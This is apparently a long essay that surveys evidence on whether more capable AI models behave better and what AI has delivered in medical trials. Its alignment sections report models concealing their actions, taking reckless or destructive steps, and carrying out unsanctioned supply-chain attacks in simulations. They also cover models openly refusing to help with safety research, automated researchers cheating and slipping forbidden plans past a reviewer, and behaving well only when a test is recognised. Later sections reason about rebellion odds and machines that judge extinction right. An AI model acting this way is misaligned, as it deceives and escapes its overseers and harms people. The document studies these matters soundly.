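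Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". A company has less reason to report cover-ups than to report that its product is safe, so Anthropic's admissions of cover-ups are more credible than its assurance of low risk. Its staff had not foreseen the risk. They gave the earlier versions wide access because the models behaved well in tests, but those tests did not resemble the long sessions on connected computers in which the worst incidents happened.

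Anthropic's later models did not keep improving in alignment. Claude Opus 4.8 was better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment and similar to Mythos Preview. Anthropic then judged Claude Mythos 5 to be about as aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, and said that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

The evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more divided. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised payments or getting round security controls. But the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such an attack, the attacker tampers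 with software that other people will install.

Simulated attacks don't show how often Astra would attack outsiders in its ordinary work. The comparison with earlier models is more informative, but an attack takes both willingness and skill, and Astra may be more skilled than its predecessors without being more willing. The distinction would make little difference to anyone whose software it tampered with, but it would matter to someone asking whether intelligence had improved or worsened the model's aims.

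OpenAI and UK AISI could both be right, because a model can become more careful with payments and still go too far in other kinds of work. UK AISI also came across unsanctioned behaviour during a routine exercise that compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. Yet *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, found no confirmed case of any model sabotaging safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often openly refused to help with the research.

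### Making models better without making them cleverer

If good conduct comes from training, better training should improve a model's conduct even if the model becomes no more capable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct test of this. In it, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

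The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 would get 0.25, because it had closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the tests for each kind of misbehaviour with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

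The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models became more honest and harder to manipulate without becoming more intelligent, as we should expect if conduct depends on training. But the improvements were far from complete. On flattery, two runs of the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

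The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it, while each team of agents could keep the best of about 150 attempts.

In a later experiment, closer to what a company might do, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This version had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and some 50 attempts, it scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The training required only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement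 learning on other tasks.

The automated researchers were not entirely honest either. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the researchers' 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In a few, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No cheating method ended up among the reported results, but these agents were not trying very hard to escape detection. The approach also depends on having a test for each failure, so a model would keep any fault that nobody had thought to measure.

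### Why a trend is hard to establish

Some of this evidence suggests that more capable models behave better. Anthropic found fewer lapses in Mythos Preview than in the less capable Opus 4.6, OpenAI found fewer in Astra than in Sol, and the larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study were more averse to coercion. Other evidence points the opposite way, including the sycophancy of the more capable models in 2024, the greater vulnerability of large models to bad fine-tuning, and Astra's simulated attacks. There is no consistent trend, and even a consistent one would be hard to interpret.

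Companies change a model's training when they see it misbehave. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times because of incidents like the stopped jobs, and thinks the final version is much better as a result. These adjustments would have been unnecessary if intelligence alone had made Mythos Preview behave better than Opus 4.6. To isolate the effect of intelligence, someone would have to give models of very different ability the same later training and the same tests. Schreiber and Goldstein did something similar for insecure code, but their models came from several companies that had already trained them in different ways.

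The tests change too. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its report on Astra saying that it had updated some of the alignment tests, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. Even an unchanged test can mislead if it gives only one number. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored them separately for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour often had different faults. A company that reports only the overall rate could therefore show no change even if its model's rate of insults halved and its rate of deception doubled.

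A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90 out of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in five of the other ten. It will score 95 per cent, yet it might misbehave half the time in real use, where there is no test to recognise. A more capable model should be better at telling a test from real work, so its score could rise even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same or got worse.

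Nobody has shown that this explains the good results of 2026, but developers take it seriously. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" about it in Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made their larger models more aware of being tested. Researchers can try to get round the problem by examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. When earlier versions of Mythos Preview concealed what they had done, their written reasoning was sometimes ambiguous, but Anthropic's researchers found that internal features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time.

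## Whether a benevolent or prudent machine would serve human ends

Even if developers overcame these problems and built a reliably good superintelligence, people might not get what they hoped for from it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists what we would have to believe before trusting a machine to be safe just because it was highly intelligent. One easily overlooked condition is that the true moral claims are good for humans when AIs apply them. Someone could be certain that a machine would do what was right and still doubt that this would be good for us.

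### A patient who refuses

A man has gangrene in one foot. He will probably live for years if a surgeon amputates it and will die within weeks otherwise, but he refuses the operation. Imagine three machines, each able to manage his care and perform the operation.

Suppose a man will die unless his foot is amputated, and he refuses the operation. An obedient machine accepts his refusal without asking why, even if he refused only because he misheard the doctor and thought he would lose both legs. A paternalistic machine wants what is best for him and thinks that means staying alive, so it sedates him and operates. A respectful machine asks him why he refused. If he misheard, it explains. If he understands and would still rather die than lose the foot, it keeps him comfortable and does not operate.

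The paternalistic machine is benevolent, since it wants the man's good for its own sake, yet he would probably be horrified by what it did. The obedient machine need not care about him at all. If he had agreed to the operation, all three machines would have performed it equally well, and an observer could not have told them apart. A long record of useful service is therefore weak evidence of what a machine will do when it disagrees with the people it serves.

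It also matters whom an obedient machine obeys. If the hospital owns it and wants to amputate the patient's foot, it will operate. Özkural (2014) warns in *Godseed* that power-hungry and corrupt people would quickly exploit AIs subservient to humans. A benevolent machine could refuse to help a tyrant, but it could also refuse to help us.

### Good machines with other plans

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence with no alignment problem. We accept that it reasons about ethics better than we do, and it respects our interests and the values we gave it. One of those values is that sentient beings should be happy. But the machine studies life on Earth and finds that almost all creatures have more suffering than joy in their lives, and that evolution has hidden this from them.

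The machine also notices that people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. It infers that we care more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness, even though we don't realise this. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if future generations never existed, and "decides to act benevolently."

Whether a life is worth starting can depend on the inference about urgency. Suppose a life contains 60,000 hours of pleasure and 40,000 hours of equally intense pain. If the two count equally, the balance is 60,000 − 40,000 = 20,000, and the life is worth starting. If pain counts double, the balance is 60,000 − 80,000 = −20,000, and it isn't. The machine could know every fact about this life and still have to decide how much weight to give the pain.

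Metzinger says the scenario is not a prediction, and he concedes that the premise about how much creatures suffer might be false. The machine might also make it false by changing our brains so that our lives go well, though the suffering of wild animals would remain. He doesn't assume there are moral truths, because his machine only tries to make our own intuitions consistent. He thinks most people could never accept the machine's conclusion because of what he calls "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on existing.

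This bias makes the machine's conclusion very hard to argue with. If a woman says that her life is worth living, the machine can put that down to bias. Gloor offers her a better defence in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, arguing that a life also contains goals, which a count of good and bad experiences leaves out. A novelist may have had more miserable hours than happy ones and still reasonably say that she would write the books again.

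Gloor also argues that the machine's conclusion depends on how its makers told it to approach ethics. If it inferred our values from our choices, it would find that people choose to live and have children, and would never attribute those choices to a bias. If it worked out what we would want if we were better informed and more consistent, it could resolve our inconsistencies in many ways, only some of which would lead to Metzinger's conclusion. We might accept that conclusion if the machine could persuade us, by argument and without trickery, that it matched what we cared about on reflection. This test is sensible, but a superintelligence might be able to trick us without our noticing.

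Pearce expects a superintelligence to be benevolent because it would feel everyone's pain, but he doesn't expect it to favour humans, which he thinks would make no more sense than favouring Aryans. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth, and suggests that it might rearrange our matter into a blissful "smart angel". Someone who wants the machine to cure her arthritis so that she can garden again might not regard this as help.

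Hendrycks reaches similar conclusions by applying familiar moral theories. A utilitarian AI would try to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings. If the energy and space that support one happy person could support a thousand equally happy digital minds, the AI would have a strong reason to replace us. A Kantian AI would treat every being that can reason as an end and never merely as a means, so it could not lie to us or kill us. It might still do little for us and leave us to live as best we could in a world designed by AIs for AIs.

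The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of a society as if we did not know our own position in it. Hendrycks thinks an AI that reasoned this way might treat us well, because it would want even the worst-off to live decently. But people who try this rarely consider that they might be animals such as cows, and AIs might similarly fail to consider that they could be human. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people choosing in ignorance would maximise average well-being, which would lead the AI back towards utilitarianism.

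These are brief sketches of theories that philosophers have long refined. Kant, for example, also thought we had a duty to help others pursue their ends, so a Kantian machine should do more than leave us alone. But he allowed much freedom about whom to help and how much, so such a machine could fulfil the duty mostly by helping other machines.

### If extinction were right

Müller and Cannon allow that a superintelligence might reflect on ethics and conclude that human extinction would be for the best. Dung says that if it were correct, "we probably ought not to resist it". It might then seem odd to call extinction a risk, just as it would be odd to call a guilty man's conviction a risk of a fair trial.

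An outcome can be right overall and still be terrible for the people it happens to. Prison, for example, is bad for a guilty man even when his sentence is just. Human extinction would likewise be a risk to us even if it were justified, and a machine that caused it would not be serving human ends.

Dung's remark is also about a machine that *is* right, but we would know only that the machine claimed to be. It might have discovered a moral truth, made a mistake we were not clever enough to find, or lied. If we gave way and it was mistaken, nobody would be left to correct the error, which is a good reason to resist even if we thought the machine was probably right.

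We may not have to give way even to a machine we knew was right. Suppose a pilot is justified in bombing a weapons factory even though the blast will kill a family next door. Some philosophers think the family would be entitled to shoot down the plane if they had no other way to survive, though others disagree. If the family is entitled to do this, people could also be entitled to fight for their lives against a machine that was doing the right thing.

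### Why a good machine might still take our side

Respect for persons would rule out the most frightening versions of these stories. If it is wrong to override people's decisions about their own lives, Metzinger's machine may argue with us but not kill or sterilise us. He says that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone, so people who disagreed could keep having children. But if an infertile couple asked the machine to help them have a child, it would presumably refuse gently. Respect for their choices would only require it to let them try.

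Moral uncertainty gives a machine a different reason for restraint. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that peacefully ending humanity would be a gain of 100, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this would be a loss of 1,000. The expected value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120,

so it leaves us alone. Waiting also lets the machine change its mind later, which extinction does not.

The result depends on the numbers. If the machine thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that replacing us with digital minds would be a gain of 1,000,000, the expected gain from that possibility is 10,000, which outweighs the expected loss. We saw the same problem with the paperclip maker that spared a city only until the city would yield enough clips. Uncertainty would protect us more reliably if the machine also refused to do anything irreversible for a small chance of a large gain. A superintelligence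 might also be less uncertain about ethics than we are.

Neither respect nor uncertainty gives the machine a reason to help humans in particular, but special duties might. Pearce compares favouring humans to favouring a race. But most people think a daughter should look after her own sick father before an equally sick stranger, and duties to parents are central to Confucian ethics. A machine might likewise owe something to the people who made it, or to everyone whose writing it learned from.

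But such duties have limits. Parents who had a child only because they wanted an unpaid farmhand have a weak claim on her gratitude, and companies build AI largely to work for them. The machine might also owe its debt to one company rather than to humanity as a whole. Even a devoted daughter may visit her father every week, pay for his nurse and otherwise live her own life. A machine with the same sense of duty might do a great deal for us without making our ends its own.

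### Kindness that pays

A machine might instead serve people because doing so benefits it. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence could lead to better treatment of humans:

- The machine may see that being kind helps it achieve whatever else it wants.
- It may acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, for instance because others will only deal with an agent they can rely on. The paperclip maker did something like this when it rewrote itself to keep its promise to Alice.
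- It may come to value human welfare for its own sake.

Fox and Shulman think that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a short encyclopaedia entry that Fox helped to write, explains why. People often cooperate because they expect a favour in return, want a good reputation or fear punishment. These motives work between agents of roughly equal power. A machine much more intelligent than we are would have little to fear from our punishments or gain from our rewards. It would also be unlikely to start valuing our welfare for its own sake because, as Bostrom argued, an agent has reason to keep the goals it already has.

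Suppose a machine values complete control of the world's resources at 100, peaceful cooperation at 30, and a failed rebellion at nothing. If its chance of winning is *p*, rebelling has an expected value of 100*p*, which is greater than 30 only if *p* is more than 0.3. A machine with a 10 per cent chance of winning should therefore cooperate, and one with a 95 per cent chance should rebel unless we can make cooperation worth more than 95.

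Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes the same comparison between cooperation and conflict, and reaches a fairly reassuring conclusion about AIs that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity. They would be less likely to win a fight, so they would have less reason to start one. But if a machine cooperates only for this reason, we can rely on its cooperation only until it is strong enough to expect to win. *AI Survival Stories* similarly argues that peace between states depends partly on each being able to hurt the other.

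Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) replied to a talk by Fox in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). He agrees that we should not assume a superintelligence would be benevolent and should design it with great care, but he thinks benevolence could still emerge by itself. Fox had used horses to show how little the powerful do for those who cannot reward or punish them. Cannon points out that the animal rights movement is growing although animals still cannot reward or punish people.

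The animal protection movement shows that concern for the weak can spread even when they pose no threat. But people also keep and kill billions of animals a year on farms, most in conditions that the movement condemns. If machines treated us as we treat animals, they might care for some of us as pets but use many others as livestock.

Cannon also doubts that a superintelligence would pursue a simple goal until it destroyed whatever made the goal possible. A machine whose goal was to win at chess would need an opponent. But it could play against a copy of itself, so it wouldn't need us. He is more convincing when he says that intelligent systems often have competing goals and adjust them to their circumstances. Such a machine might become kinder over time, although having several goals doesn't guarantee that any of them is kind.

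His broader hope is that the evolutionary pressures that made humans more benevolent would do the same for machines. Hendrycks thinks those pressures would make AIs kind mainly to one another. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

*rB* > *C*,

where *r* measures how closely related the two are, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is 0.5, so a gene for helping a brother can spread if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between a person and a machine *r* is effectively zero, and no benefit is large enough. Groups of cooperating individuals can also outcompete other groups, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including humans unless the humans contributed something.

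For now, people decide which AIs to copy, and their choices could make AIs friendlier, just as breeders made dogs much friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks worries that companies under pressure from competitors will choose whatever AI gets results, and will leave more and more of the choosing to the AIs themselves.

### What people could offer in trade

Perhaps people would always have something to contribute. Economists have known for two centuries that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from operating. A machine might hire people for the same reason.

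But the gain from trade may be very small. Suppose a machine can do an hour of human work for ten cents, and anyone can get another such machine at the same price. No employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than ten cents for that hour. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year will earn at most $200.

The surgeon's secretary does better because there is only one surgeon. If machines were equally scarce, and one could earn $50 doing other work in the time it took to do an hour of human work, using it for that hour would cost $50, and a person could charge nearly as much. But companies can copy software as long as they have enough chips and electricity, so competition would push the price of the work down towards the cost of running another copy.

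A wage of $200 might also buy more than it does today, because machines could make clothes and furniture very cheap. They would be less likely to do the same for land and energy, since they would use both themselves. Some customers would pay extra for a human priest or footballer. People who owned machines, or shares in the companies that did, could live well without wages, as long as someone enforced their property rights.

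Suppose a man earns $200 a year and lives on land where solar panels would bring in $5,000. A purely self-interested machine would gain more by taking his land than by hiring him. Trade is better for the machine only if theft is difficult or costly. Some people therefore propose giving AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that even a machine whose only goal is making paperclips would do better to buy steel than to take it. This could work well with machines of roughly human ability, which would need the courts to protect their own property, but a machine that could defeat the police wouldn't need the courts.

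### Hinton's mother

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to much of modern AI, thinks that neither control nor self-interest will be enough. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton proposed people stop trying to dominate AI and accept the position of a baby whose mother protects it. According to Entrepreneur, he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

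"Controlled" is a strong word for a baby's influence over his mother. He can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but he does not decide where they live or what he eats. Hinton's model is attractive because a mother wants her baby to thrive whether or not he can reward or punish her.

Hinton also responded to the worry that a superintelligence would remove its own instincts. According to ABC 17 News, he said that most caring AI mothers would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". This is the argument for goal preservation again, and it applies only once the machine cares about us. Hinton said he didn't know how to build such a machine. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* likewise treats writing code that would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem.

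*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) presents a preliminary version of the proposal in a tiny simulated world. One neural network, the "mother", trains another, the "child", to look after people who get thirsty. The child can give someone water, replace poisoned water, or earn a reward by doing a task of its own. The child grades each action from 0 to 1 according to how much harm it can still avoid afterwards. If the water is poisoned and only two steps remain, doing its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to help safely, so that action gets 0.2, while replacing the water gets 1. If any actions have a grade of at least 0.5, the child must choose one of them.

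This veto works better than making harmful actions less attractive. Suppose the child values its own task at 100 and replacing the water at 10. If it multiplied these values by their grades, 0.2 and 1, the task would score 20 and the water 10. The child would still choose its task, and the person would go thirsty. The veto blocks the harmful action however large the reward. In the main experiment, which also tested whether the child spoke harmfully, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials after the mother had gone.

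This is still far from a superintelligence. Balogh fixed the definition of harm in advance and did not test a child more capable than its mother. There is also no general result on whether a child able to remove the veto would choose to keep it. Hinton hoped for a machine that would not *want* to stop caring, and a veto that the machine cannot remove is closer to the kind of control he had given up on.

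Other critics doubt that we should want a motherly AI at all. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hendrycks warns that very helpful AI could leave people enfeebled, and notes that many of us can already barely find our way around our own neighbourhoods without a phone.

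Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks that if machines settle every uncertainty and choose the best option for us, we could lose skills and may also get out of practice at caring about anything. Rousse distinguishes catering to people, which means giving them what they want, from caring for them, which means helping them develop aims of their own and act on them. Caring for someone may require going against their immediate wishes, as a physiotherapist does when she makes a patient get out of bed and walk.

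A good mother does the same, but she also prepares her child to manage without her. A superintelligence might never see a reason to prepare us for independence, because we would never catch up with it. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" for this sort of relationship. To pass, an AI would have to recognise and avoid the danger of "domesticating" humans by manipulating what they want or restricting what they can do.

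The man with gangrene would have good reason to want his machine to pass. A mother is right to give her four-year-old medicine he refuses, because he can't yet understand what will happen without it. A machine as far above us as she is above him might think the same about a grown man who refuses to have his foot amputated.

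## What narrow and general AI deliver in medicine

The hopeful argument also claims that narrower tools could not deliver the benefits people want from a superintelligence. Medicine is a good place to test this claim because new cures are high on most lists of those benefits, and researchers have already tried both narrow systems and general models in randomised trials, which assign people to one method or another by chance.

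### Reading mammograms

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast-screening programme, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

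Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews results showing that radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, false alarms were equally common in both groups.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20 per cent, and the whole interval is below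 that limit. But the interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening catches. With AI it was

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 0.805,

or 80.5 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent without. This looks like a clear improvement, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to pointless treatment. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Many of the others were probably cancers that the next routine screening would have found later, but some may have been harmless.

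An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the gain real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly, and Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths. The most reliable result is the saving in radiologists' time, which came from a system that can only read mammograms.

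Other narrow systems have done well. In a trial with 685 patients, software that flagged suspicious tissue during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Most of the extra adenomas were small. Another system checks the eyes of people with diabetes for damage without a specialist reading the images, so a narrow system can have some of the autonomy that people associate with advanced AI. It correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with such damage and 90.7 per cent of those without it.

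### A drug for scarred lungs

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and often kills. Existing drugs can slow it but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI system to look for a protein that might drive the disease and another to generate molecules that would block it. The first system picked TNIK, and the second produced the drug now called rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work took about 18 months from finding the protein to choosing a molecule for further development.

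New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on a larger scale. BiopharmaTrend reports that rentosertib's phase 2a trial, published in 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Each patient took either a placebo or rentosertib at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

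These are striking figures for a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had only about 18 patients. If one patient had gained an extra 360 millilitres for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have risen by 20 millilitres, as much as the placebo group's average decline. The trial was also meant mainly to test safety and tolerability, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Serious side effects were uncommon, but Drug Discovery and Development quotes the researchers as saying that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The trial lasted twelve weeks, which is too short to show whether patients live longer.

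A phase 3 trial should give a much better answer. It will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient received a dose in September 2026.

### Whether any AI-discovered drug has approval

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the FDA, the American drug regulator, by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its owner, Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. In the pill's two main phase 3 trials, about 70 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. In June 2026 it also beat an approved rival, Sotyktu. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill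 bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the share on Sotyktu.

Zasocitinib is very probably a good drug, but it is less clear that AI discovered it. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the protein the drug had to block was already a known target. In an interview with Dermatology Times, Takeda's programme lead described AI as an efficient way to design and screen more compounds. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

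China has gone further, at least on a generous definition. Its regulator has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19. *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, in Global Times, describes it as the country's first AI-assisted drug in the most innovative category. A chemical method reduced a library of 49 billion compounds to just over 100 candidates. An AI model then cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine performed well in laboratory tests. Global Times is a state newspaper repeating the developers' account, but AI plausibly saved the chemists a great deal of testing, though they still spent about two years improving the molecule they chose and taking it through trials.

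### General models and difficult diagnoses

General models could help in a different way, because it is rarely clear at the start which narrow system a patient needs. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, published by Microsoft researchers in June 2025, tested AI on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI began with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's "orchestrator" had a language model play a panel of five doctors. One listed likely diseases, another chose tests, a third looked for mistakes, a fourth watched the cost and a fifth checked the others' work.

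With OpenAI's o3 model, the orchestrator diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced British and American doctors averaged 20 per cent on a sample of them. But the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. They were also generalists, most of whom would have referred such patients to a specialist. Every case involved an unusual disease, so the test could not show how often the AI would raise a false alarm about a healthy person with a headache. Most of the accuracy also came from o3 itself, which got about 79 per cent right without the orchestrator, though it ordered more expensive tests.

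A good diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't test why the doctors with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

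A related trial, published in 2025, was more favourable. It asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, though they took longer. So a general model can help doctors, at least when they answer questions about hypothetical cases. Members of the public may benefit less. An Oxford-led study from the same year gave nearly 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned some of them a chatbot to consult. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but the people who consulted them named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without a chatbot.

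All these models are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient forgot to mention. There is also some evidence from ordinary clinics. In 2025, Penda Health and OpenAI compared nearly 40,000 visits at Penda's Nairobi clinics, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned of possible mistakes and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the assistant. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in whether they said they felt better.

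Sánchez concludes that the proven benefits are in narrow detection tasks. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that the benefit depends on how easily a doctor can check the output. A radiologist can look again at a spot that software has circled, but to check a fluent argument that a patient has a rare disease, a doctor has to do most of the diagnosis herself.

### Misplaced trust and lost skill

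In another trial from Sánchez's review, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training about AI received advice from a language model. Some of them got advice with deliberate, serious errors in three of six cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who got unaltered advice, so the training did not fully protect them. The trial doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

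Narrow tools can also mislead. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 among the most experienced. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, so the study does not show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

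Doctors who use AI might get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of their patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The drop is large enough to matter to patients. The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but the study did not test that explanation.

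But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random. The patients examined later may have been healthier, or the doctors busier, and three months is too short to show that a skill is permanently lost. If the loss is real, it would matter most when the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it. A superintelligence could make the problem worse if it did everything so well that doctors stopped practising their skills.

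### Whether medicine lacks intelligence

Some medical harm comes from a lack of intelligence in the broad sense. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Better judgement could prevent many of these errors, and better ideas could lead to drugs that nobody has thought of.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks how much more intelligence would help in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good when it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that might hold back even a very intelligent AI:

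- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and a patient's lungs take time to recover.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superb mind could predict them only slightly better than we can.
- People impose constraints, including laws, ethical limits on experiments, and their own reluctance to change.
- Physical laws forbid some things altogether.

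Amodei expects these limits to matter a lot at first, but thinks AI would gradually find ways around most of them, for example by designing better experiments. He predicts powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. His main reason is that much of this progress depends on a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. These discoveries, he says, often came from small groups and could have come earlier. He thinks many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

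### Ten years, four of them discovery

Suppose a drug takes ten years, of which discovery takes four and trials and approval take six. If AI makes discovery *s* times faster and changes nothing else, the total is

*T* = 4/*s* + 6.

With discovery ten times faster, the total time is 0.4 + 6 = 6.4 years. An infinitely clever machine that made discovery instantaneous would reduce that to six years, saving less than five months more.

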